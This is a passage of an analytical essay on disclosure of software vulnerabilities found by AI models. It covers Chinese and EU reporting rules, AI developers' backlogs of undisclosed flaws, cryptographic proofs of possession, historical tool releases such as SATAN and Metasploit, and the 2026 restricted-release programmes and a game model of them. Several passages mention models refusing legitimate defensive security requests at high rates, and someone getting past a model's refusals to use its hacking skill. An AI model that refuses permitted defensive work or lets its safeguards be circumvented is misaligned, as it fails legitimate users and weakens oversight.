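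| In force since | 2010 | 1 September 2021 | 11 September 2026 |

China's rules also forbid anyone to publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, unless the vendor and the authorities agree. Finders may not give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the vendor, which rules out coordinators such as CERT/CC. The ban on early publication resembles Culp's proposal to withhold exploits, but it removes the threat of publication that Schneier thought made vendors act, because it applies even if the vendor never fixes the flaw.

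Critics mainly worry about who reads the reports. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced how the industry ministry shares them with other bodies, including one that belongs to China's main civilian spy agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days. Its evidence was mostly that the increase came in the year after the rules took effect. The government has enforced the duty to report. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and told its maintainers. The ministry suspended its cooperation with the company for six months for not promptly telling the ministry too.

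Mayoral-Vilches (2026) notes in *Certifying Ghosts* that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act normally requires vendors to report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it. They must send a final report 14 days after a fix is available. Most of the act's other duties, such as handling flaws throughout a product's supported life, apply from 11 December 2027.

Before the EU adopted the law, more than fifty security experts objected in an open letter that the reports would give dozens of government bodies a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse or criminals could steal. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but let a national team delay forwarding a report when sharing it would be risky. The danger is also smaller than in China, because each flaw on the list is already known to at least one attacker. But other attackers don't know about it and would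 want it because it works in practice.

Intruders have stolen such lists from well-meaning holders before. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen password to read 185 private reports in its bug database. Mozilla rated 53 of the flaws severe. It had fixed 43 of these by the time the intruder saw them, but the other ten were still open, and the intruder used at least one to attack Firefox users. So a holder can limit the damage from theft by fixing flaws quickly, but a regulator cannot fix other people's products.

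Mayoral-Vilches objects instead that the EU's trigger assumes attacks are rare and easy to notice. If AI agents constantly probe every product, vendors may have evidence of exploitation everywhere, or miss the fainter traces that automated attacks leave. The US government has started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to coordinate work on vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the government had oversold it, though it might help organisations decide what to patch first.

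### What AI developers hold

AI developers search other people's software partly to test their models and partly to get the flaws fixed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that within a month of launch, its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them still undisclosed. If Healey's estimate was right, that is hundreds of times as many as the US government was keeping secret in 2016.

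The main developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published rules for handling such flaws, and Syed and Khan note that both provide for human review and coordinated disclosure. OpenAI's policy, announced in June 2025, deliberately left the timing of disclosure open by default. Anthropic began with the usual 90 days, but in November 2026 its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut this to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, effective in 2027. According to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026), Anthropic shortened the deadlines because AI makes others more likely to find the same flaws.

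A shorter deadline reduces that risk. In the earlier example, where an attacker finds the flaw every 300 days on average, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of an attacker finding it during the embargo from 26% to about 10%. But a deadline works only if maintainers can meet it, and they have not fixed most of the flaws Anthropic has reported. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 of them, about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

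Lbath and colleagues break down the same total by how the reports reached maintainers. Projects had fixed 25% of the reports that an outside firm reviewed first, but only 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. For programmes that send fewer, carefully chosen reports, the share fixed was between 58% and 94%.

Sending fewer reports helps, but so does working with projects that have chosen to take part and have built the testing into their normal work. Such projects use OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic testing service for open-source projects. It had sent nearly 24,000 reports by 2021, and maintainers fixed 71% of them within 90 days. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October 2026, also scans only projects that sign up. The scanner may not have solved the problem of checking the results, since curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 reports that the project had published, according to VulnCheck's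 *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, gives a much more critical account of the backlog. It counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. These figures are hard to compare with the 629 patches above because the ledger includes many findings that nobody has confirmed. About 30,600 of the findings had not been made public. Many are probably minor or mistaken, but someone who stole them could use a good model to check them with much less effort than finding flaws from scratch.

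Anthropic's new deadline could therefore do harm if Anthropic applied it strictly. In the earlier example, a secret flaw causes users 1 unit of harm a day and a public, unpatched one causes 20. If a volunteer needs 200 days to fix the flaw regardless of the deadline, keeping it secret until then causes 200 units of harm. Publishing it on day 30 causes 30 + (170 × 20), or 3,430.

Sending maintainers something they can use would help more. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This moves the checking from volunteers to companies that can pay for it, but it also means the companies hold the unchecked findings for longer.

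AI developers have their own interests too. Unlike a spy agency, Anthropic does not gain by leaving flaws open, but finding large numbers of flaws helps it advertise its models, whether or not anybody fixes the flaws. It can also protect itself first, and it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, where it needed nobody else's help.

### Proving possession without giving details

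A government or AI developer that keeps flaws secret asks the public to take its word that they exist. It can use two cryptographic methods to provide some evidence without publishing the flaws.

The simpler one is a *hash commitment*. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find another file that produces the same string. The holder writes a report on the flaw, adds some random characters and publishes the hash of the resulting file. Once there is a patch, the holder publishes the file, and anybody can recompute the hash to check that the report existed when the hash was published. Without the random characters, someone who suspected a particular flaw could guess the wording of a short report, hash it and look for a match.

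When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of reports and exploits that they could not yet release. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

A commitment proves only that the holder had a certain file, and the file's contents could be wrong. A dishonest holder could also publish a thousand hashes and later reveal only the files that turned out to describe real flaws. Outsiders can catch this if the holder publishes a complete list and records what became of every entry. The ledger still listed the 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, so VulnCheck could count them.

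Syed and Khan also propose using hashes inside the disclosure process. A person's approval to send a report would be tied to the hash of the evidence and a list of recipients, and would lapse if either changed. In a test, their program accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones, though they had written all the requests themselves. The scheme would not stop an approved recipient from leaking the report.

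A *zero-knowledge proof* can establish that the secret works. It shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For a software flaw, the statement might be "I know an input that makes this version of the program write outside its memory". The holder and the public agree on a checking program that runs the target on a given input and reports whether this happens. The holder privately runs the checker on the secret input and produces a mathematical proof that the answer was yes. Anyone can verify the proof, which reveals nothing else about the input.

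Google used such a proof in March 2026. Its quantum computing team had designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. The team withheld the design but published a proof that it gave correct results on thousands of test inputs and stayed within a stated size. In April the security firm Trail of Bits found mistakes in the checking program and used them to forge a proof of an even better design, which it did not have. Google corrected the program. The forgery did not disprove Google's claim, but it showed that such a proof is reliable only if the checking program is correct.

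Maintainers have little use for either method, because they need the details to fix the flaw. The methods are more useful for convincing customers, regulators or rival researchers that a flaw exists without giving them details they could leak. However, a zero-knowledge proof also reveals to attackers which program has a flaw.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that tests of unreleased models had led researchers at each company, working separately, to weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These are faults in the underlying mathematics, so they have been there from the start. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and offered no proof of the kind Google had used.

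A patch cannot repair a weakness in the mathematics of a cipher, so users have to replace the cipher. The companies said that the *post-quantum* standards, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected because they rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Other organisations may take much longer. Until they switch, an eavesdropper can record their encrypted messages and keep them until someone works out how to read them. Switching ciphers later will not protect messages that have already been recorded.

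A warning without details suits this situation fairly well. It lets owners start replacing their ciphers and gives attackers little they can use, much as Project Zero's early notices do. But owners can't tell which of their systems are at risk or how urgently they need to act. The government added to the confusion on 2 December. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) pointed out that three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA separately called the discoveries a "significant threat" the same day.

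The sharper dispute was over whether the research should continue. *The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause it, and to confine later work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. It reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

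Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, responded to the idea of a pause the day before the companies' statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should hold back discoveries that threaten systems in use while others prepare, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. She argued that people come to trust ciphers that survive attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though cryptographers have made the same argument since Kerckhoffs.

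A pause would reduce the risk of theft, since spies can't steal a result that nobody has produced. But a rival could still find the result independently, and defenders would know less about which ciphers to abandon first. The choice therefore depends on whether a rival is more likely to steal the result or to find it independently. Two companies found weaknesses separately, but this gives Goldwasser only limited support, because they have not said whether they found the same ones and both used models that nobody else had.

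The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging the question, because it reads foreign communications and could benefit from a weakness that only it and two companies understand. It publicly urged a rapid move to the new standards, sooner than even the companies expected, which suggests that it put defence first in this case. But outsiders can't check what it does with the details in the meantime.

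## From hiding a flaw to restricting the tool that finds flaws

An AI developer with a stockpile of software flaws can also withhold the model that found them. People argued over whether to release security tools long before AI, most famously in 1995 and 2003.

### SATAN and Metasploit

In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema finished SATAN, a program that examined computers over a network, listed their security problems and explained how to fix them. Dietz (1995), in *Summary*, reproduced Venema's plan to release it in three stages. Selected experts would get it on 24 February, selected major sites on 15 March and everyone on 5 April, giving some defenders a 40-day head start. The CERT Coordination Center examined a test version and wrote an advisory about it.

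Farmer and Venema's SATAN reported problems without exploiting them. Venema said the two also had more intrusive tools that they did not intend to give away.

The plan still caused alarm. *Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995) quotes the head of the US Defense Department's computer-security team, who compared it to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. A security consultant made the comparison with rocket launchers instead. Farmer himself expected "serious damage to some people", but thought SATAN would make administrators more careful. He recalled in Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014) that his employer, Silicon Graphics, had offered to let him release SATAN only to its own customers, and that he refused and lost his job.

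SATAN looked only for known problems, which intruders had exploited for years. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, noted that information about these problems had been hard to find and collate, and that SATAN made it available to anyone. This is close to the complaint in *Frazer's Magazine* that Hobbs had taught thieves a method already in print. But Christopher Klaus, who wrote a rival scanner, pointed out that his had been on the internet for two years.

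Farmer later said that "the Internet survived", though he gave no figures for attacks or repairs. The staged release also leaked. Kevin Mitnick broke into Farmer's system and took an early copy, and Klaus said that other early versions had reached the computer underground.

Metasploit went further than SATAN because it included working exploits. HD Moore released the first version in October 2003 with 11 exploits, rewritten in a common format so that testers could use them reliably. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalled that experienced exploit writers dismissed the second version as a toy for script kiddies. He told The Decibel Podcast that vendors had wanted exploits kept private, and that he refused because only wide publication would make vendors take security seriously. Schneier makes the same argument for full disclosure.

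Moore also rejected giving access only to trusted groups. "Partial disclosure never works", he said in Roberts's *The mind of HD Moore*, citing a case in which CERT sold early information about a flaw and somebody built an exploit from it. But he accepted some delay, saying in InformationWeek's *Q&A* that he usually waited for a patch before releasing an exploit, unless the vendor was very slow.

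Attackers did use Metasploit soon after new exploits came out. In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) ran its exploits against their own decoys to learn what traces they left, then searched four years of records from decoys at about 50 sites for the same traces. Attempts peaked around the day after an exploit's release and stopped within a day or two. The researchers had expected amateurs to spread the word and attacks to fade slowly, so they inferred from the quick stop that well-organised groups were responsible.

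The numbers were small, and the method partly produced the pattern. In their main search, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier kept only traces whose busiest day fell within five days of a release, so they would have missed an exploit that attackers took up slowly. They also could not count defenders who used Metasploit to test their own systems. According to Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), Metasploit had about 33,000 users when Rapid7 bought it in 2009 and at least 200,000 a month within a year or two. It is now a standard tool for professional testers, but its popularity doesn't show whether it has prevented more attacks than it has helped.

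### GPT-2

The first large dispute of this kind in AI concerned GPT-2, a model that wrote text. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) but released only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a software security term for coordinated disclosure.

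*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. During that time, the company worked with four research organisations that studied misuse, bias and ways to detect the model's writing.

EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the comparison with software made no sense. People who find a software flaw withhold it to give the vendor time to fix it, but no vendor could fix society's vulnerability to fake news. OpenAI had also set no date for a full release, and EFF thought the risk would only grow as powerful institutions reproduced the work. OpenAI eventually released the full model, but that didn't address EFF's objection to the comparison.

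Other people reproduced GPT-2 within months. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reported that OpenAI knew of five such groups. Two students at Brown University published their version, partly to show that replication was feasible, while a student in Munich decided not to publish his. One of the Brown students, Vanya Cohen, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

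OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which announced the largest version, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI's staff had watched public forums, where the few people discussing misuse seemed to have little technical skill, but the staff could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Holding back the largest version probably achieved little by the end, since readers rated its writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next size down.

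The harms predicted from GPT-2 did not visibly occur, but this doesn't show whether delaying its release prevented them. The model may have been too unreliable to be much use to a spammer.

### Do the norms of software security transfer?

Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that these arguments might not suit AI. They proposed judging a publication by whether it would help attackers or defenders. It helps attackers only if they would not otherwise have got the knowledge and can apply it. It helps defenders only if they didn't already have the knowledge, enough of them work on a defence, a good defence exists, and the defence can reach the people who need it.

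Publication therefore makes the most difference to people with moderate skill, who can use a discovery but could not have made it. Publishing an exploit that anyone can run extends this group to people with very little skill.

The table compares the main factors. Shevlane and Dafoe discussed the cases in the first two columns, and the last column applies their factors to the models that developers now restrict.

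| Factor | A software flaw | A model that imitates people | A model that finds flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often, by finding the flaw themselves | Some governments could, but many weaker groups could not | Few could build one, but many could download one |
| Could they use it? | Only with an exploit | Easily, if they have the model itself | Increasingly easily, since it can also write exploits |
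| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch | Often none | A patch for each flaw it finds |
| Can the defence spread? | Yes, through updates | Only if people change their habits | Yes, but maintainers may have thousands of patches to write |

Shevlane and Dafoe's main example was a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise each other by voice, an ability nobody wants to remove. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require surveillance of ordinary calls and would raise false alarms. Criminals could also train their own models to evade it. They tentatively concluded that publishing would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI research, and more often than in software security.

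That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to models that find software flaws, because software can be patched and trust in voices can't. But the first factor is a stronger reason for secrecy here than it was for individual flaws, since training a leading model takes far more money and expertise than finding one bug. Shevlane and Dafoe were also too optimistic about patches. They said vendors could easily distribute them, but large organisations can take more than six months to install some.

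Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise everyone could publish and blame everyone else. This makes sense for a profession setting its norms, but a single company can't impose its choice on its rivals. If one of them will release an equally good open-weight model next month, withholding a model delays access to that capability by only a month.

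### How a restricted model differs from a hidden flaw

An embargo on a flaw has a natural end when a patch removes the flaw, but a model that finds flaws can search the next version or another program even after maintainers fix everything it has found. The model's developer therefore needs some other reason to end the restriction, such as a fall in the number of serious flaws the model still finds or another developer's release of an equally good model.

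For a model, the equivalent of rediscovery is independent development, which is slower than finding a flaw again and involves fewer people because it takes computers, money and skilled staff. But it can end the secret much more abruptly, because a company that publishes a model's parameters gives the whole capability to everyone at once, while a second finder of a flaw may tell only the vendor.

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can record what users ask for, refuse requests and close accounts. Nobody can do this with a published flaw, because reading about it leaves no useful trace. Monitoring still has limits, because a tester who wants an exploit to check her own server may send the same request as a criminal who wants to attack it.

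The developer can no longer monitor how a model is used if somebody steals its parameters, often called the *weights*, and runs it elsewhere. The developer can't recall them, just as ETSI could not make TETRA's ciphers secret again. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

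It is debatable whether restricting a model counts as security through obscurity. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and described what it could do. An approved user's login works like a key because Anthropic can cancel it, so in that respect the restriction is ordinary access control. The weights are more like a secret design, because a single leak exposes everything.

For the hospitals in the earlier example, though, the restriction does work by obscurity. Their mail server has the same flaws whether or not criminals have the model, and until somebody patches it, the hospitals are relying on attackers not knowing about those flaws. Kerckhoffs's principle is compatible with such temporary help, but it implies that the hospitals shouldn't count on it for long. Solaiman and colleagues similarly wrote of GPT-2 that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy once motivated people could replicate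 the model.

### The case for restricted release

The argument for giving a model to selected defenders first has four premises:

1. The model would give attackers something they lack.
2. Defenders with early access turn it into fixes that users install.
3. Attackers do not build, steal or download an equally good tool in that time.
4. The harm to defenders without access is smaller than the gain.

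If the first or third premise is false, the restriction barely hinders attackers, and the excluded defenders go without the tool for nothing. Both premises were weak for SATAN, because Klaus's scanner was already public and early copies of SATAN leaked. If the second is false, the restriction only delays attacks, because the same flaws remain for attackers to find later. GPT-2 had this problem, because fake news had no equivalent of a software patch.

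The second premise is more plausible for models that find software flaws. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 Firefox flaws using Mythos Preview. The third premise is harder to defend, given what the open-weight GLM 5.3 could already do to Firefox.

The fourth premise does not follow from the other three. Even if early access produces many installed fixes, most of them may be in large companies' programs, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used library has to use an older model.

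### The race between patch and exploit

Landolt and colleagues modelled restricted release in July 2026 as a game with three players: an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses one of three policies:

- *public release*, which gives the new model to both sides at once;
- *pre-release*, which gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker some weeks later;
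- *embargo*, which leaves both sides with the previous model.

The defender and attacker then race over each flaw. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and release it, then wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw, or identify it from the released patch, and then build an exploit. Each side attempts one step per weekly round. An exploit's weekly damage is proportional to the share of users without the patch.

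The model that each side uses determines its chance of completing a step. If the chance is *κ* per week, the step takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, so a series of steps takes

*T* = 1/*κ*₁ + 1/*κ*₂ + …

Landolt and colleagues use the following estimates for Mythos Preview and Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6.

| Chance of success each week | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 22% | 31% |
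| Building an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Writing a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Testing the patch | 29% | 37% |

An attacker with Opus 4.6 needs about 11.7 weeks (1/0.22 + 1/0.14). A defender with Mythos Preview needs about 10.2 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37, plus one week to release the patch).

The next table applies this to a single flaw, assuming that each side takes exactly its average time, users install the patch at a steady rate over nine weeks, and the attacker doesn't study the patch. In the last column, a week in which half the users haven't installed the patch counts as half a week of exposure.

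| Who has the new model | Exploit ready | Patch released | Weeks of full exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side (embargo) | Week 11.7 | Week 13.2 | 6.0 |
| Both sides (public release) | Week 7.1 | Week 10.2 | 7.6 |
| Only the defender (pre-release) | Week 11.7 | Week 10.2 | 3.1 |
| Only the attacker | Week 7.1 | Week 13.2 | 10.6 |

Giving both sides the better model speeds them both up, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to 3.1, and users still take as long as before to install the patch. Pre-release instead puts the defender 1.5 weeks ahead. Pre-release cuts exposure by more than half, even though this lead is small compared with the several weeks that luck can add or remove, and only about a sixth of users have the patch when the exploit is ready.

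The full game, in which the attacker can also study patches, gives a similar result. When both sides advance together from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the defender's score barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, though attacks become more frequent. When the attacker stays one model behind, the score improves to −9.47. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's score depends on the gap in capability between the two sides rather than on the level they share.

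### How much the model proves

The game's setup almost guarantees the direction of this result, because a defender who has the best tool can hardly suffer from the attacker having a worse one. The game adds an estimate of how much the gap between the tools helps the defender, which depends on the rates in the table.

Nobody has measured those rates. Landolt and colleagues had the AI model GPT-5.1 play five security experts, gave them benchmark results and asked them to estimate each rate. They then varied the estimates at random within the range over which the simulated experts disagreed, and pre-release was the best policy in 80 to 95% of the trials. This is weaker support than it seems, because all five experts were the same model and may share mistakes that varying their estimates would not reveal.

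The estimates conflict with part of Landolt and colleagues' explanation, which is that the attacker finishes first because the defender has more steps. With their rates for GPT-4o, the defender would release a patch after about 35 weeks, while the attacker would need about 39. The defender also finishes slightly earlier with the rates for o4-mini, a later OpenAI model. Who finishes first depends on how good a model is at each step as well as on the number of steps, so the level of capability that both sides share can matter after all.

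The best length for a pre-release is even less certain. The estimate for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. Both figures depend on what each week of delay costs the developer. Landolt and colleagues had no data on this, so they tried a range of costs and chose one at which the length of the delay was a real trade-off.

A more serious problem is that the game has only one defender, who always gets the new model under a pre-release, whereas real programmes give access to some defenders and not others. The table gives a rough estimate of exposure for those without access. If attackers also have only the old model, these defenders have 6.0 weeks of exposure, compared with 7.6 after a public release, so they benefit from the restriction even though they never use the new model. But if attackers steal the new model or get an equally good one, the figure rises to 10.6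 weeks.

Suppose that 20% of users depend on defenders with access to the model and 80% on defenders without it. If the restriction holds, it reduces average exposure by about 2.2 weeks compared with public release. If attackers have an equally good model from the start, the restriction increases average exposure by about 2.4 weeks. With these numbers, restricting the model is worthwhile only if the chance that attackers have such a model from the start is below about 48%. If half of users depend on defenders with access, that limit rises to about 67%. Admitting more defenders therefore makes the policy less dependent on keeping the model from attackers, provided that the added defenders don't leak it.

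The game also includes at most three flaws at a time, while Anthropic has reported thousands. In the game, the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got and always has somebody available to write and test a patch. A volunteer maintainer with hundreds of reports has neither advantage. If she needs 29 weeks to release a patch whichever model she uses, keeping the new model from attackers for the whole race only shortens her users' exposure from about 26 weeks to 22.

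## Restricted release in practice: who gets the models and what the first results show

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave selected defenders AI models, or less restricted versions of models, that they withheld from the public. Landolt and colleagues call this policy pre-release. Anthropic started first, and its programme is the only one whose effects anyone has measured across many firms.

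### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven other organisations that could use it as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software.

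Members could use the model on their own software and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, examine compiled programs, protect employees' computers and run *penetration tests*, which are authorised attempts to break in. It offered up to $100 million of free use, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

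Independent researchers did not get the model, according to Mosk. Companies controlled from China or Russia couldn't get it either, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members first had to meet security requirements, which is sensible because an intruder could reach the model through any of them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

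Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It would not open the model to everyone until it had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to let defenders work. In June it had no such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had them.

Anthropic restricted the next versions too. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners, then suspended access when the US government issued an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval.

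In October Anthropic changed how defenders get access to its models. Its Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. Every tier includes Mythos 5.1 and loosens the filters that block ordinary users' cybersecurity requests. Glasswing's members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. Teams can now apply based on the work they do, even if their employer doesn't maintain critical software, but Anthropic still decides which teams to accept.

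### Was the model more dangerous than public ones?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its results for Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic's announcement. According to Mosk's summary, the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier.

The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public. Nobody defended the network, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a company that watches for intruders.

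Other tests suggest that the lead over public models was sometimes modest. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. In an academic test with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. These results support the restriction, though a public model could also help an attacker. The public versions of the leading American models refuse many hacking requests, so the practical difference is larger than the gap in scores.

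### OpenAI's two levels of access

OpenAI mainly restricts what its models will answer. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved defenders. The first, *Daybreak Blue*, gives them general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen ordinary users' cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends it for reviewing code, analysing malicious programs and checking patches. The second, *Daybreak Red*, gives them models that OpenAI has trained for security research. These models will also build exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

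Individuals can apply as well as organisations. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use, limits them to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. In September it began requiring hardware security keys for individual accounts.

OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits into one attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
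|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference here because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training makes it refuse such requests. The test contains only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how often ordinary defensive questions are refused. Such refusals do seem to have been common, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

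GPT-5.6-Cyber was not clearly more skilled than the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was better at turning known flaws into exploits, but Sol did better in a test of finding and reporting flaws, and on ExploitBench within the standard step limit. Much of Sol's skill is available to anyone who can get past its refusals, whereas an outsider who wanted Mythos Preview had to steal it or get into a member's account.

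OpenAI became more cautious with its next generation. In August it delayed a model, Astra, that had reached a level of hacking ability in safety tests that the company considered critical. On 5 November it released a version trained for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave it to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest.

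GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research tools. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber's cybersecurity capability Critical, which is higher than the High rating it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI has tried to reach defenders who have less money. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. In late September, OpenAI also offered access to the Ukrainian government. Under *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the models' findings in open-source projects and help patch the vulnerabilities.

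O'Shei (2026) objects in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford compliance contracts, while independent maintainers still have to deal with whatever automated tools find in their code. Patch the Planet and the subsidies partly address this problem, but maintainers who receive help from OpenAI's programme still depend on the company to choose which projects to examine.

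### Google's Fairwind Program

Google said on 30 September that it would release Gemini 4 Argon only to a select group for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Google gives selected defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon through its Fairwind Program, without the model's usual restrictions on cybersecurity work. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the model had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

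### The Firefox fixes

Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes are the clearest case of a defender using early access to Mythos Preview to produce patches. Mozilla was not a named launch partner, so the benefits reached beyond that group. It employs people to fix bugs, and Firefox normally updates itself, so making and delivering the fixes was easier than it would be for most volunteer projects.

Firefox still had serious flaws after the fixes. Bot Mutiny reported that by November GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. The model also showed that 30 known problems were worse than people had thought. Some of the 81 may have been in new code, and others may have been too hard for Mythos Preview to find.

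Defenders would need early access to each new generation of model. Mozilla again began adding fixes soon after OpenAI sent the reports.

### Firms with and without Mythos Preview

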